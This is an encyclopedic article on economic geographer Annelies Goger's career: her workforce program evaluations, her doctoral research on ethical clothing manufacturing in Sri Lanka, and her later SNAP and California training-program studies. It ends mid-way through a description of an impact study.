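# Annelies Goger's career in economic geography and workforce policy

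## Education and first workforce research, 1995 to 2006

Annelies Goger is an American economic geographer who works on US workforce policy, which covers the public and private programs that help people find work, train for it or change occupation. Economic geography is the study of where economic activity takes place, why, and how it affects people and places. As of August 2026, Goger was director of research at UpSkill America, an initiative of the Aspen Institute, a nonprofit policy organization. The conference biography *Annelies Goger* also lists this post. Goger previously held a fellowship at the Brookings Institution, completed a doctorate on the clothing trade, and spent about seven years at firms that evaluate public programs for the agencies that run them. The dates below come from Goger's 2023 curriculum vitae.

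| Dates | Degree or post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Bachelor's degree, sociology | Brandeis University |
| 1999–2000 | Communications coordinator | Alternatives for Communities & Environment |
| 2003 | Master's degree, city and regional planning | University of California, Berkeley |
| 2004–2006 | Policy analyst | Social Policy Research Associates |
| 2006–2014 | Graduate researcher and instructor | University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill |
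| 2013 | Doctorate, geography | University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill |
| 2013–2014 | Research associate | Duke University |
| 2014–2015 | Senior associate | IMPAQ International |
| 2016–2019 | Senior associate | Social Policy Research Associates |
| 2019–2021 | David M. Rubenstein Fellow | Brookings Metro |
| From 2021 | Fellow | Brookings Metro |

### The public workforce system

Much of this work concerns the public workforce system, the US network of federally funded job centers, local workforce boards and training programs. When Goger entered the field, the Workforce Investment Act of 1998 governed the system. The Department of Labor sent money to the states, which passed most of it to local areas, each with its own board. Some areas covered a single city and others a whole state.

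The public used the system mainly through one-stop career centers. Jobseekers had previously gone from office to office, and the centers were meant to bring the separate agencies and programs together. These included the Employment Service, which matches people with vacancies; the act's own programs for adults, laid-off workers and young people; and vocational rehabilitation for people with disabilities. Services came in tiers. Anyone could use the core services, such as job listings. People who needed more received intensive services, such as a full skills assessment or help from a case manager. Some of them then received an individual training account, a kind of voucher to spend with an approved training provider.

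Congress replaced the act in 2014 with the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act. The new law kept the boards and the centers, now called American Job Centers, and merged the core and intensive tiers into one.

### From Brandeis to Berkeley

Goger entered Brandeis University in Massachusetts in 1995 as a pre-medical student. In Brookings' *Meet Annelies Goger, David Rubenstein Fellow in the Metropolitan Policy Program*, an interview adapted from a podcast, she recalled that sociology classes changed her direction. They introduced her to the study of poverty, and her mentors led her to questions about race, gender and how the economy and society shape each other. She graduated in 1999 with a degree in sociology and concentrations in women's studies and environmental studies.

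Goger then spent a year at Alternatives for Communities & Environment, an environmental justice nonprofit in Roxbury, Massachusetts, running the communications strategy and quarterly newsletter and building a donor database. Goger's 2019 curriculum vitae also lists a year, from 2000 to 2001, as office manager at a San Francisco nonprofit that deals in tax-credit financing for affordable housing. Goger began the master's program at Berkeley in 2001, with a concentration in housing and community development.

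At Berkeley, Goger worked as a researcher for the planning scholar Karen Chapple on a project funded by the National Science Foundation. The research was on whether community-based organizations trained people for information technology jobs better than government programs did. Goger has called the work "my introduction to workforce development", and she wrote her master's report on the same kind of training.

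In *Community Technology Centers*, Servon (2004) wrote that IT jobs paid well, many entry-level ones required less than two years of training, and hiring managers cared more about applicants' skills than their degrees. A trade association estimated that employers would need about 1.15 million IT workers in 2002 and would be unable to fill about 579,000 of those jobs. The association's members stood to gain from a larger supply of workers, and its estimates had already fallen since 2000. If the openings were real, a short course could move someone from unemployment into a good job, and Servon argued that such courses belonged to economic development more than to social welfare. Wolf-Powers was less hopeful. Groups such as Per Scholas in the Bronx were teaching computer repair and network configuration to people without college degrees, but Wolf-Powers thought that more training of this kind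 had done little to change how companies organized work, which limited how far these employees could rise.

Goger summarized the Berkeley findings in one line, writing that the research showed community-based programs were effective at improving soft skills. Chapple (2006) gave a fuller account in *Networks to Nerdistan*, which probably draws at least in part on the same project. From surveys and interviews with almost 700 workers and training providers, Chapple concluded that disadvantaged people were getting into IT through personal and organizational ties and soft skills (the ability to communicate and deal with others), and that community-based trainers were best placed to help them. Chapple also thought that changes in the US workforce system were working against this kind of mobility by making the networks that led to jobs even more exclusive.

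In *Promising Futures*, Chapple (2005) studied whether graduates of community-based programs in the New York, San Francisco and Washington regions kept the gains from their first jobs. PHENND's *New Report* (2006), a notice from a Philadelphia higher-education network, described it as the first study to follow such graduates over time. Firmer evidence came later, but only for one provider, Per Scholas. According to Work Shift's *A much watched tech program aims to give alumni a second bite*, researchers compared Per Scholas graduates with a control group of similar adults. After two years, the graduates earned an average of $3,746 a year more. After seven years, they earned $40,494 against $35,651, so their advantage had grown in dollars but shrunk from 26% to 14%. These results are good evidence that this type of training can raise earnings, but they do not settle Goger and Chapple's original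 comparison with government training, because the control group was not made up of government trainees.

### First years in program evaluation

In February 2004 Goger joined Social Policy Research Associates, a firm in Oakland, California, as a policy analyst. The firm evaluated public programs, studying how they were carried out and whether they changed outcomes for the people they served. Over the next two years and four months Goger visited job centers in 11 states, wrote reports for the Department of Labor, and trained workforce staff in four states to use performance measures.

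In *Workforce Development in Rural Areas*, Dunham, Goger and colleagues (2005) examined how one-stop centers could serve people spread over thousands of square miles. Late in 2004, the firm's researchers spent four days in each of five areas, in Pennsylvania, Georgia, New Mexico, Iowa and Oregon. The New Mexico area covered almost 36,000 square miles, with about 13 people per square mile. The team interviewed administrators, center staff, partner organizations, employers and jobseekers, and mapped every office it could find nationwide for 1979, 1999 and 2004.

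The number of offices fell by more than a quarter between 1979 and 1999 and then recovered. By 2004 non-metropolitan areas had 9% more than in 1979, and the team thought the 1998 act was a likely cause. The comparison is uncertain because the 1979 data covered unemployment insurance and job service offices, while the 2004 data covered only one-stop centers, which states reported inconsistently. Dunham and colleagues warned that these differences might explain part of the change. Only one of the five areas they visited had gained offices since the act, by opening small sites in libraries and churches. The others mostly converted existing Employment Service offices, and opening new full-service centers often reduced the total number of sites.

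Every substitute for a nearby office had a drawback. Vans and travel vouchers were expensive or hard to schedule, the telephone worked only for simple matters, and only slightly more than half of rural residents used the internet. The partner agencies in the centers coordinated informally, so how well they worked together depended on how well their staff got along. In most of the areas, sharing costs was the hardest part of the partnership. Dunham and colleagues judged that the services met the needs of most rural customers, but perhaps not those of poor people in the most remote places or of some ethnic minorities. They could not generalize to all of rural America from five case studies.

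Local officials also told the researchers of a "job/skills mismatch," saying that factory, mining and farm jobs had gone and that workers lacked the education for the better-paid jobs that had replaced them. Goger later disputed this kind of diagnosis when people applied it to the national labor market.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance

The firm's largest project in these years for Goger's later direction was an evaluation of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for workers who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Congress created the assistance in 1962, with eligibility rules so strict that few workers received it. Later laws widened it and moved the emphasis from compensation to retraining. In 2002 Congress merged it with a separate program for workers affected by the North American Free Trade Agreement and added new benefits. After that reform it worked as follows:

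1. Someone petitions the Department of Labor on behalf of a group of workers. Company officials or the workers themselves filed most petitions, but from 2002 job center and state agency staff could file as well.
2. The department investigates whether trade caused the job losses and, if it did, certifies the group. Congress cut the time allowed for this from 60 days to 40. It also admitted "secondary" workers, whose employers supplied parts to a certified firm or finished its goods.
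3. State staff visit the workplace, often before the decision, to help people claim unemployment insurance and to explain what the job centers offer. Several states set up temporary centers at or near the plant.
4. Members of a certified group apply individually. Staff assess their skills, help with the job search and can approve up to 104 weeks of occupational training, plus 26 weeks of remedial education.
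5. When unemployment insurance runs out, the program can pay a further 26 weeks of income support to workers who are in training, have completed it or hold a waiver. Those in approved training can then draw another 52 weeks, and longer if they need remedial classes. To keep this support, a worker had to enroll within 8 weeks of certification or 16 weeks of leaving the job, whichever came later, unless staff granted a waiver.

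Two further benefits were new in 2002. A tax credit covered 65% of health insurance premiums. Workers aged 50 or over who quickly took a lower-paid job could skip training and instead receive half the difference between their old and new pay, up to $10,000 over two years.

Goger was one of seven named authors of the evaluation's first report, *Initial Implementation of the Trade Act of 2002* (D'Amico, Dunham and colleagues, 2009). In May and June 2004, the firm's field staff visited twelve states and one local office in each, where they interviewed the officials who ran the program. They picked the states at random, with better odds for those where the program was busiest. The findings therefore show how administrators saw the reform less than two years after it began, and include workers' experience only secondhand.

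Officials liked the 40-day limit, which let them reach workers sooner, and they welcomed the longer income support. Nearly all of them thought the enrollment deadline was too short, since many courses started only a few times a year and many workers wanted to look for a job before accepting that they needed to retrain. To protect workers' eligibility for the new tax credit, staff exempted nearly everyone from the deadline by issuing training waivers, which they had to renew every month. This led to a great deal of paperwork and, as far as D'Amico and colleagues could tell, little change in when people began training. Few laid-off workers used the credit, because most could not afford the remaining 35% of the premium.

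The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, was more positive that September. Its report *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2004) concluded that most workers were enrolling in services faster than in earlier years, partly because of the 40-day limit. The evaluators also credited the limit. They disagreed with GAO mainly about whether training itself had sped up, and their only evidence on that question came from interviews in a small number of offices.

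They also found that the help a worker received depended heavily on the local office. Where staff also enrolled trade-affected workers in the Workforce Investment Act's program for laid-off workers, those workers were likely to get a thorough assessment of their skills and interests. Elsewhere the assessment could be cursory. Ten of the twelve states reported funding shortfalls in fiscal year 2004, although Congress had doubled the training budget to $220 million and the Department of Labor had substantial reserves that no state had claimed. Few workers took the allowances for moving to a job elsewhere, which officials attributed to workers' strong wish to stay in their home communities.

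None of this could show whether the program left workers better off. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), a later part of the evaluation, addressed this question by comparing participants with a matched sample of people who had claimed unemployment insurance. The program's authorization lapsed on July 1, 2022, and the Department of Labor stopped certifying new groups of workers, though those already certified could still receive benefits.

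Goger traces her turn to geography to this project. In the Brookings interview she said that studying the program in local areas around the country made her think about globalization and how people and places cope with rapid economic change. She grew up in a former steel area of New Jersey, and she has said that her interest in industrial change comes from that history and from her experience as a working-class student who had to teach herself how to get into college. The workers in the program were American, and Goger also wanted to know what was happening "on the other side of supply chains", in the countries where the work had gone. In 2006 she left the firm to begin a doctorate in geography at Chapel Hill.

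## Doctoral research on clothing supply chains, 2006 to 2014

At Chapel Hill, Goger studied under the geographer John Pickles and wrote a dissertation on ethical manufacturing in Sri Lanka's clothing industry. Goger also taught undergraduates, mapped North Carolina's historical textile plants and worked on a National Science Foundation project about the end of international clothing quotas.

### Economic geography and value chains

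The British geographer Doreen Massey thought differences in cost could only partly explain where firms make things. In the Brookings interview, Goger named Massey's *Spatial Divisions of Labor* (1984) as a favorite book and drew two points from it. The first was that social, political and ideological forces also shape how firms organize production, so economic pressure alone does not decide what happens to a region. The second was that researchers need to update basic categories, such as "employer" and "worker", as the economy changes. The interview took place years after the doctorate, but the first point is close to the argument of Goger's work on Sri Lanka.

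That work used the vocabulary of global value chains. A global value chain is the sequence of firms in different countries that design, make and sell a product. In clothing, the most powerful are usually the retailers and brands that place the orders, which researchers call lead firms. Governance means the ways buyers, states, standards bodies and others set and enforce the terms on which suppliers produce. Upgrading is a supplier's move to more valuable, more socially responsible or less polluting production. In *Repositioning in the Global Apparel Value Chain in the Post-MFA Era*, Athukorala and Ekanayake (2014) set out four stages of economic upgrading for a clothing manufacturer:

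| Stage | What the manufacturer does | What the buyer still does |
|---|---|---|
| Cut, make and trim | Cuts, sews and finishes the garment | Designs it, supplies the fabric and ships the product |
| Original equipment manufacturing | Also obtains and finances the fabric, and packs the goods | Sets the specifications and handles shipping |
| Original design manufacturing | Handles everything from design to delivery | Sells the clothes under its own brand |
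| Original brand manufacturing | Sells under its own brand | Nothing; the manufacturer no longer depends on a lead firm |

Social upgrading means better pay, conditions and rights for workers, and environmental upgrading means production that does less damage. Goger examined whether buyers' private standards and industrial upgrading made suppliers more competitive and people better off in Sri Lanka, a common hypothesis in value chain research. Development institutions were also adopting the value chain framework, so the hypothesis had practical consequences.

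### Sri Lanka after the quotas

From 1974 the Multi-Fibre Arrangement allowed rich countries to limit clothing imports from developing countries, with a separate quota for each country and product. Athukorala and Ekanayake explained that the quotas helped spread the industry but also held it back. When importing countries restricted Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan, manufacturers from those places opened factories in countries that could still export more. Those countries then faced quotas too. Sri Lanka faced strict limits while its share of US and European imports was still very small. But a quota also assured a country of some access to the market, however competitive China was.

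Trade negotiators agreed in 1994 to remove the quotas in four stages. Most importing countries kept most of them until the last day, December 31, 2004, and some limits on Chinese clothing lasted until the end of 2008. Many analysts expected China, India and countries near the main markets, such as Mexico and Turkey, to take business from smaller exporters. Sri Lanka had a great deal to lose. Textiles and garments grew from 2% of its exports by value in 1977 to 46% in 2009, according to *Ethical Trading and Sri Lankan Labour Practices in the Apparel Sector* (2014) by Kanchana Ruwanpura, a development geographer who has studied the same industry since 2008. In 2010 the European Union also withdrew a trade preference that Sri Lankan industrialists had regarded as a lifeline.

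Sri Lanka nevertheless kept its share of the world market. Athukorala and Ekanayake, who interviewed executives at eleven exporting firms and analyzed customs records, attributed this to specialization in lingerie and upmarket casual wear. Once quotas no longer forced buyers to spread their orders across many countries, buyers could build longer relationships with fewer suppliers, which made quality and punctual delivery more important.

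In their article *Living Wages* (2016), Goger and Ruwanpura explained why retailers do not always choose the cheapest factory. Factory wages make up only 0.5% to 4% of a garment's retail price on average. Retailers risk losing more money when they order too much and have to mark it down, so a supplier that can make small batches may be worth more to them than one with the lowest price. Leading Sri Lankan manufacturers offered this flexibility and made ethical production central to their business. Strong labor laws and local norms that valued education and opposed child labor made their claim to produce ethically easier to support.

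### The dissertation

Pickles and Goger, in *DDRI*, the record of a National Science Foundation grant for the project, listed three research questions:

1. How were buyers, consumer groups, unions and the state changing their priorities for ethical programs as the world economy changed?
2. How did these programs differ between villages and export processing zones, the industrial areas that governments set aside for exporters?
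3. How did Sri Lankan debates about women's roles affect labor relations in the factories and the programs themselves?

In Sri Lanka, Goger planned to combine interviews, factory visits, surveys, managers' life histories, focus groups with workers and archival research. The plan also included interviewing people in Europe and the United States who ran or influenced ethical programs, and observing the forums where companies and other groups negotiated standards. Three grants from 2010 paid for the fieldwork: $22,750 from the Social Science Research Council, $13,400 from the Fulbright program and $12,000 from the National Science Foundation. A further $5,800 from the US Department of Education supported study of Sinhala, Sri Lanka's most widely spoken language.

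The finished dissertation, *Managing Global Guilt and Local Norms* (2013), focused mainly on mid-level managers, who had to keep their factories competitive while complying with global standards and respecting local ideas of proper conduct. In the abstract, Goger wrote that very little was known about how these managers prioritized ethical concerns in their daily work. Focusing on managers also had a drawback. Ruwanpura and Wrigley, who interviewed Sri Lankan managers about codes of conduct, cautioned that managers' views may differ from what happens on the factory floor.

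Goger's main conclusion was that the industry's attempts at ethical manufacturing had "mixed and uneven effects" and did not straightforwardly confirm the hypothesis about upgrading. In the project report to the National Science Foundation, she reported that a shortage of labor and national concerns about women had first pushed the industry toward ethical practices, and that demand from Western consumers added to the pressure only later. Managers wanted to empower young women, but the industry also reproduced patriarchal relations, and this tension limited efforts to raise skills and move into higher-value work. Buyers did not offer the higher prices or additional orders that had been expected in return for ethical innovations. Many producers were compensating by reorganizing their factories to be more efficient and flexible, which required skilled workers who would stay.

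Goger used these results to argue for a less centralized theory of governance. Early value chain research concentrated on the lead firm and what it required of suppliers. In Sri Lanka, a theory focused on lead firms would leave out the labor shortage and the arguments about women's work, although both affected what factories did. Goger therefore proposed studying several sources of power together, along with the conflicts among them. Athukorala and Ekanayake noted a similar shift in newer value chain studies, which gave more weight to national policies and institutions. A theory with many sources of power describes a case like Sri Lanka more fully, but makes it harder to predict the effects of a given code or factory program elsewhere.

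The dissertation also questioned the idea that a t-shirt is either ethically made or not. Goger treated ethical production as a continuing process in which unequal groups dispute what "ethical" means.

### Managers and the "empowered" worker

Goger published two journal articles from this research in 2013. *From Disposable to Empowered* is about the factories' switch to lean manufacturing, which aims to cut waste and respond quickly to orders. It opens at Finewear Garments, a factory with 2,900 employees, where three male managers presented the change to Goger. They said that other parts of the company called the factory "Finewear University" and came to copy its methods. A banner with that name hung over the shop floor, above a large training schedule.

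The managers were proud that employees now made decisions they previously could not make. Goger recounted that the managers had also put up banners around town so that workers would feel powerful when walking with their families. They were annoyed by visitors who saw headscarves, heard the title "machine operator" and assumed that conditions were as bad as in other countries.

Male managers at Finewear objected to the undervaluation of women's work. This surprised Goger because feminist scholars had documented the opposite. Melissa Wright used the phrase "myth of disposability" for the way managers describe women in poorer countries as replaceable, a description that helps firms profit from their work while undervaluing it.

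According to the abstract, Goger argued that managers were redefining what it meant to be a garment worker. They reorganized the work to win workers' willing cooperation and drew selectively on "Sri Lankan" culture to justify more flexible production. Colonial history and existing social hierarchies affected how they did this and how much value the factory produced. Goger concluded that upgrading is not driven purely by economics and does not guarantee lasting competitiveness or more equal development.

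The managers' enthusiasm may well have been sincere, but they also had a practical reason for it, because lean production depends on trained people and factories were struggling to find and keep them. Planet Lean, a magazine that promotes the method, reported that productivity in a pilot plant at the Sri Lankan manufacturer MAS Holdings rose by nearly 30% within a few months and by 80% over two years. The pilot plant was the company's best, so other factories might not have matched it. *Devolution, Job Enrichment and Workplace Performance in Sri Lanka's Garment Industry* cites research in which firms that gave lower-level employees richer jobs and more skills became more productive and profitable. This evidence doesn't contradict Goger, who was asking whether workers also gained a more equal position.

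The article won the prize for best graduate student paper from the Economic Geography Specialty Group of the Association of American Geographers. Goger also received the association's A.K. Chakravarti Award for student work on South Asia that year. A Cambridge University Press book, *Labour in Global Value Chains in Asia*, later reprinted the article next to a chapter by Ruwanpura on health and safety.

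### Three eco-factories

The second article, *The making of a 'business case' for environmental upgrading*, appeared in the journal *Geoforum* and follows a single investment from the retailer to the supplier. The British retailer Marks & Spencer wanted to become a world leader in sustainability, so it tried out greener clothing factories. In 2008 its suppliers built three of them in Sri Lanka, including one built by MAS Holdings. They were among the first anywhere.

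A "business case" is an argument that a socially or environmentally better choice will pay for itself. Here the argument was based mainly on the factories' reduced costs and on what Goger called exceptionally favorable circumstances in Sri Lanka. Even so, the suppliers were ambivalent about whether they had enough commercial reason to invest.

Goger traced their doubts to how costs and gains were divided. The suppliers had to invest upfront with no guarantee of a return, while Marks & Spencer could present the factories as evidence of its leadership whether or not the suppliers recovered their money. Lower running costs could repay a supplier over time if orders continued and the buyer did not demand lower prices in response, so how much a supplier kept depended on its bargaining power. A price premium or a long-term commitment to buy would have reduced the risk, but Goger found in her wider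 project that ethical innovations had brought neither higher prices nor more orders.

The factories had been open for only a few years when Goger studied them, so she could not measure their full return. The suppliers' doubts still matter, because the business case should have been stronger in Sri Lanka than in most places.

Later research in Pakistan found a worse form of the same problem. For *The 'Factory Manager Dilemma'*, Khan, Ponte and Lund-Thomsen (2020) interviewed senior managers at 21 clothing suppliers that advertised an environmental certification, and then four of the suppliers' main US and European buyers. The buyers' sustainability departments asked for greener production, while their purchasing departments pressed for lower prices and changed orders at the last minute. Khan and colleagues concluded that the suppliers bore the consequences of these purchasing practices and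 also lost profit. They also pointed out that suppliers that upgrade early may gain an advantage, but once most competitors have upgraded too, upgrading becomes a condition of getting any orders.

Workers may still benefit from environmental upgrading where suppliers do not. Khattak and Saleem (2021), in *Environmental upgrading leading to social upgrading in global value chains*, studied clothing firms in Bangladesh and Sri Lanka and found a positive relationship between environmental and social upgrading. According to their abstract, environmental projects led to training and new skills, which raised wages, bonuses and allowances, and working conditions also improved. This qualifies Goger's account but does not contradict it, since a factory can pay its staff more and still fail to recover its investment. If that happens often, though, other suppliers have little reason to make similar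 investments, and the gains for workers will not spread far.

### Garments Without Guilt and workers' own accounts

Sri Lankan manufacturers also tried to turn their reputation into a national brand. Around 2006, members of the Joint Apparel Association Forum, the main industry body, planned to sew a "Garments Without Guilt" label into clothes made in the country. According to Ruwanpura's book *Garments without Guilt?* (2022), the industry came to see the label as unrealistic but used the name to market Sri Lanka to retailers as a safe choice. Goger wrote a case study of the campaign for a 2014 book on workers' rights in supply chains.

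Ruwanpura's own research began with the workers. For the 2014 paper, she spent seven and a half months in two factories outside the free trade zones and, over two years, interviewed 90 workers in their homes. Twenty workers kept journals for a year. The journals had gaps because workers left out incidents they thought normal and a few feared managers would read what they wrote. Ruwanpura also interviewed managers, union officials and labor activists, and could compare the groups' accounts.

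She concluded that the industry's ethical claims were partly justified, and that workers deserved much of the credit. Workers had won regular employment, safer conditions and union rights through labor struggles before and after independence. After Sri Lanka opened its economy in 1977, women in the new export factories protested against their conditions, and by the late 1980s the state had responded with rules on safety, hygiene and transport home after overtime. Sri Lanka therefore already had much of what foreign buyers later required. The buyers' codes had not secured a living wage, freedom of association or collective bargaining, and the last two had weakened since 1977.

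Goger and Ruwanpura agree that Western buyers and shoppers did not create Sri Lanka's better standards, but they explain those standards differently. Goger's project report emphasized the labor shortage and national concerns about women, while Ruwanpura emphasized organized struggle. The two explanations are compatible, since workers can demand more when employers are short of staff. Ruwanpura has stronger evidence about what employment was like for workers, and Goger has stronger evidence about why managers acted as they did.

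Pay was the clearest failing. In their joint article, Goger and Ruwanpura reported that operators in the factories they studied in 2011 earned 15,000 to 20,000 rupees a month, including bonuses and overtime. The legal minimum for sewing operators was lower, at 10,075 rupees (about $66) in 2016, and was below the minimums in India and Bangladesh even after adjustment for local prices. Campaigners' estimates of a living wage were much higher than operators' earnings. Goger and Ruwanpura held employers, unions and the state responsible for the minimum wage, which the three set together, and called on buyers to pay prices high enough to make a living wage possible.

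Goger later moved closer to Ruwanpura's explanation, writing in an endorsement of *Garments without Guilt?* that Sri Lanka's better health and safety record was due as much to workers' movements as to the industry's own programs. Ruwanpura has also given the companies credit, telling Groundviews (2022), a Sri Lankan news site, that their attention to factory buildings was in many ways unmatched in South Asia.

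### Value chain reports at Duke

After her doctorate, Goger spent a year at Duke University's Center on Globalization, Governance & Competitiveness, which applied value chain analysis to policy questions, often for international organizations. The work relied more on trade data and existing studies than on fieldwork.

Goger, Bamber and Gereffi (2014) wrote *The Tobacco Global Value Chain in Low-Income Countries* for the secretariat of the World Health Organization's tobacco control treaty and for UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body. Governments were worried that anti-smoking policies would impoverish farmers in countries such as Malawi and Zimbabwe, and were debating how to help them switch to other crops. Goger and her colleagues argued that tobacco control was not the farmers' main problem. World cigarette sales had grown from 5.26 trillion in 2000 to 5.81 trillion in 2012, largely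 because of demand in Asia. Falling demand was therefore an unlikely cause of farmers' difficulties up to then, although sales might have grown faster without control policies.

Goger and colleagues were more concerned about buyers' power. A few cigarette companies and leaf merchants dominated the trade, and some merchants had colluded to keep prices down. In US data for 1980 to 1998, the grower's share of the price of a pack fell from 7 cents to 2 cents, while the tobacco companies' share rose from 37 cents to 49 cents.

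Merchants were also signing more farmers to contracts that supplied seed, fertilizer and credit in exchange for an agreed amount of leaf. These contracts accounted for 62% of Zimbabwe's tobacco sales in 2013. They helped small farmers enter the market but left them with the risk of drought or pests, and farmers who fell into debt found it harder to change crops. In Indonesia, by contrast, many tobacco farmers already grew other crops and had several sources of income. The report therefore recommended broader rural development and regulation, tailored to each country, over programs that only encouraged farmers to replace tobacco.

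The second major report drew on Capturing the Gains, an international project to which Goger had contributed as a doctoral student. Forty researchers in 15 countries had studied when trade benefits workers and small producers as well as firms. In *Developing countries in the global apparel value chain*, a project paper on clothing exporters, Bernhardt (2013) found that economic upgrading did not automatically lead to social upgrading but seemed to make it more likely. *Capturing the Gains in Africa* (Goger, Hull and colleagues, 2014), a background paper for the OECD's *African Economic Outlook*, brought together the African results on clothing, horticulture and tourism. Clothing did worst, with every African country in the comparison having declined both economically and socially.

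Goger and colleagues concluded that joining a value chain was not enough to make small producers and vulnerable workers better off. Poor infrastructure, skills gaps and gender inequality held back all three industries. They recommended investment in skills and infrastructure and stronger labor rights, and warned that growing trade within Africa could set off a race to the bottom if regional labor standards did not improve. Goger also co-wrote *Comparing Egypt and Saudi Arabia's Wheat GVC* with seven others, a brief on how two large wheat importers organized their supply.

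## Evaluating training and food programs, 2014 to 2019

In October 2014 Goger returned to program evaluation as a senior associate at IMPAQ International, a research firm with an office in Oakland, where she worked until December 2015. According to her 2019 curriculum vitae, she led the analysis and writing for a large employer survey, visited job centers across the country to study access for workers with disabilities, and supervised two junior analysts. That survey was probably the basis for *Employer Views about the Short-Time Compensation Program*, a 2015 report to the Department of Labor that she wrote with six others. Under short-time compensation, an employer cuts many workers' hours instead of laying some of them off, and the state pays those workers part of their unemployment benefit. Goger also co-wrote a review of research on how customers experience American Job Centers.

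In January 2016 she went back to Social Policy Research Associates, where she had been a policy analyst a decade earlier. As a senior associate, she managed research projects and teams. Her clients included the US Departments of Labor and Agriculture, California's Employment Training Panel and the California Workforce Association. She worked on evaluations of federal job-training programs and of grants that paid community colleges to retrain workers. She was also first author of a draft review of the evidence on Trade Adjustment Assistance.

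### Two kinds of evaluation

In an implementation study, evaluators find out how staff run a program and how people experience it, mostly through interviews, site visits and surveys. Goger's early reports on rural job centers and Trade Adjustment Assistance were implementation studies. In an impact study, evaluators estimate how much a program changed outcomes for the people or firms that took part, which requires estimating what would have happened without it (the counterfactual).

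The most reliable way to evaluate a program is to offer places at random, so that people with and without a place are alike on average. Evaluators often can't do this with a program that is already running, so they compare participants with similar non-participants. Researchers call this approach quasi-experimental. Its weakness is that people who sign up may differ from those who don't in ways that no dataset records. Even when evaluators match the two groups on many characteristics, they can find large benefits from a program that had no effect in a randomized trial.

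Goger's two largest projects of this period combined both kinds of study.

### Food assistance for elderly people

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, gives low-income households money for food. In 2020, 46% of eligible people aged 60 or over took part, compared with 83% of all eligible people, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Combined Application Projects*.

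The department had let states try various ways of making the program easier for older people to use. It had studied some of them separately, but Burt, in *Supporting Statement for the Evaluation of Alternatives to Improve Elderly Access*, noted that there was no comprehensive assessment of their relative effects. Social Policy Research Associates took on that task, with the research firm Mathematica as a subcontractor. The completed study, which the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Evaluation of Alternatives to Improve Elderly Access to SNAP* summarizes, covered five measures in nine states:

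| Measure | What changed |
|---|---|
| Elderly Simplified Application Project | A shorter form, automatic checks against other data, 36 months of enrollment and no interview at renewal |
| Combined Application Project | A joint or simplified application for people on Supplemental Security Income, a cash benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled |
| Standard medical deduction | A fixed deduction from income for households with documented medical costs above $35 a month, which can raise their benefit |
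| Recertification interview waiver | No interview at renewal for elderly and disabled people |
| 36-month certification | Renewal only every three years |

The combined application and the medical deduction had to be cost-neutral, so a state that used them to help some households might have to reduce benefits for others. The department wanted to know about these trade-offs as well as about enrollment.

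The team planned to spend three days in each state interviewing officials, frontline staff and community organizations. It would also use state case records to track applications, caseloads and "churn", in which people drop out of the program and soon re-enroll. For the study of older people's views, the researchers planned about 200 interviews and eight to ten focus groups. They wanted to hear from people in the program, people who had applied but were not in it, and people who had not taken part. They would draw the first two groups at random from state records and find the third through a commercial panel, using local organizations to fill gaps.

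Goger led the interviews. In a March 2020 Brookings commentary, *For millions of low-income seniors, coronavirus is a food-security issue*, she wrote that the team had completed 193. Participants had trouble following their doctors' dietary advice because they could not afford or obtain fresh produce and healthy proteins. She wrote that older people stayed out of SNAP because they did not know they qualified, could not manage the application, expected too little money or felt ashamed. In 2018, about 20% of the elderly households that applied received only the minimum benefit of $16 a month. Most of the five measures made applying or renewing easier, so they could do little about shame or small payments.

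Levin, Negoita, Goger and colleagues completed the final report in 2020. Three of Goger's co-authors, Negoita, Levin and Paprocki, later used the same research for *Can the State Take the Burden?* (2023), an article on frontline staff. They compared two of the policies and concluded that staff carried out a policy less faithfully and less consistently when it gave them more work. Applicants might then face some of the burden the policy was supposed to remove. This is a good reason to study implementation and impact together, since a policy can fail because it was a bad idea or because overworked staff never fully put it into practice.

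The design limited how far the results could apply elsewhere. The researchers chose states that had already adopted at least one measure and that varied in region, administration and participation, so the sample was not random. States often ran several measures at once, which made it hard to separate their effects. Older people recruited by community organizations may also have known more than others about available help.

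Later research provides firmer estimates for one of the measures, the combined application, which 18 states adopted between 1995 and 2010. In *Transaction Costs and the Take-up of Social Safety Net Programs*, Kleinman (2026) compared changes in enrollment between states that did and did not adopt it, and between single recipients of Supplemental Security Income, who usually qualified, and married ones, who often did not. The combined application raised SNAP participation among recipients aged 60 or over by 8 to 13 percentage points, from about 40%. It seemed to work best where enrollment was automatic, as in New York, which mailed people a payment card that they activated by buying food. This comparison is less certain because states chose their own versions. An earlier estimate that Kleinman cites was only 1.3 points, but it covered low-income older Americans in general, many of whom could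 not use the combined application.

The evidence on the other measures is weaker. *Adoption Of Standard Medical Deduction Increased SNAP Enrollment And Benefits* linked the deduction to a 20% rise in the number of eligible households taking part, but also noted that states had cut benefits elsewhere to pay for it. The AARP Public Policy Institute found higher participation among older people in states with longer periods between renewals. In a survey by APHSA, an association of state human services agencies, agencies and community groups said the simplified application had reduced paperwork and churn, although the agencies run the project and so are not neutral judges of it.

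### California's employee training program

California created the Employment Training Panel in 1982 to help employers train their current workers. Employers may spend too little on training because competitors can hire the workers they have trained. A small tax on employers funds the panel, which oversees about $100 million a year, according to Bergson-Shilcock (2026). The panel reimburses employers for approved training only if workers complete it and then stay in their jobs for 90 days at an agreed wage.

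State law requires regular outside evaluations, and in 2017 the panel hired Social Policy Research Associates to do one. Goger was first author of the 2018 final report and presented the findings to the panel with Marian Negoita in February 2019. The two then wrote a paper for a Brookings conference on automation and the middle class. *State-Level Policies to Incentivize Workplace Learning* (Negoita and Goger, 2024) is the journal version, which *Economic Development Quarterly* first published online in 2023. The effect sizes below come from the conference version of the same title (Negoita and Goger, 2020).

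For the implementation part, the team interviewed 23 people involved in the program and surveyed 673 participating employers. Employers said the money helped them keep workers, train them on new equipment and make training more regular, but many found the rules confusing and the paperwork heavy. Most of the money went to larger companies. Ninety percent of companies took part through contracts that covered several employers, but two-thirds of the funding went through single-employer contracts, and about half of the companies with those contracts had at least 250 employees. Nearly two-thirds of the trainees were men, probably because much of the training was in manufacturing and construction.

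The impact study worked as follows:

1. The team took a random sample of 1,000 companies that the panel had funded in 2017–2018, and a pool of 3,000 that it had not funded that year. The data came from Dun & Bradstreet, a business information company.
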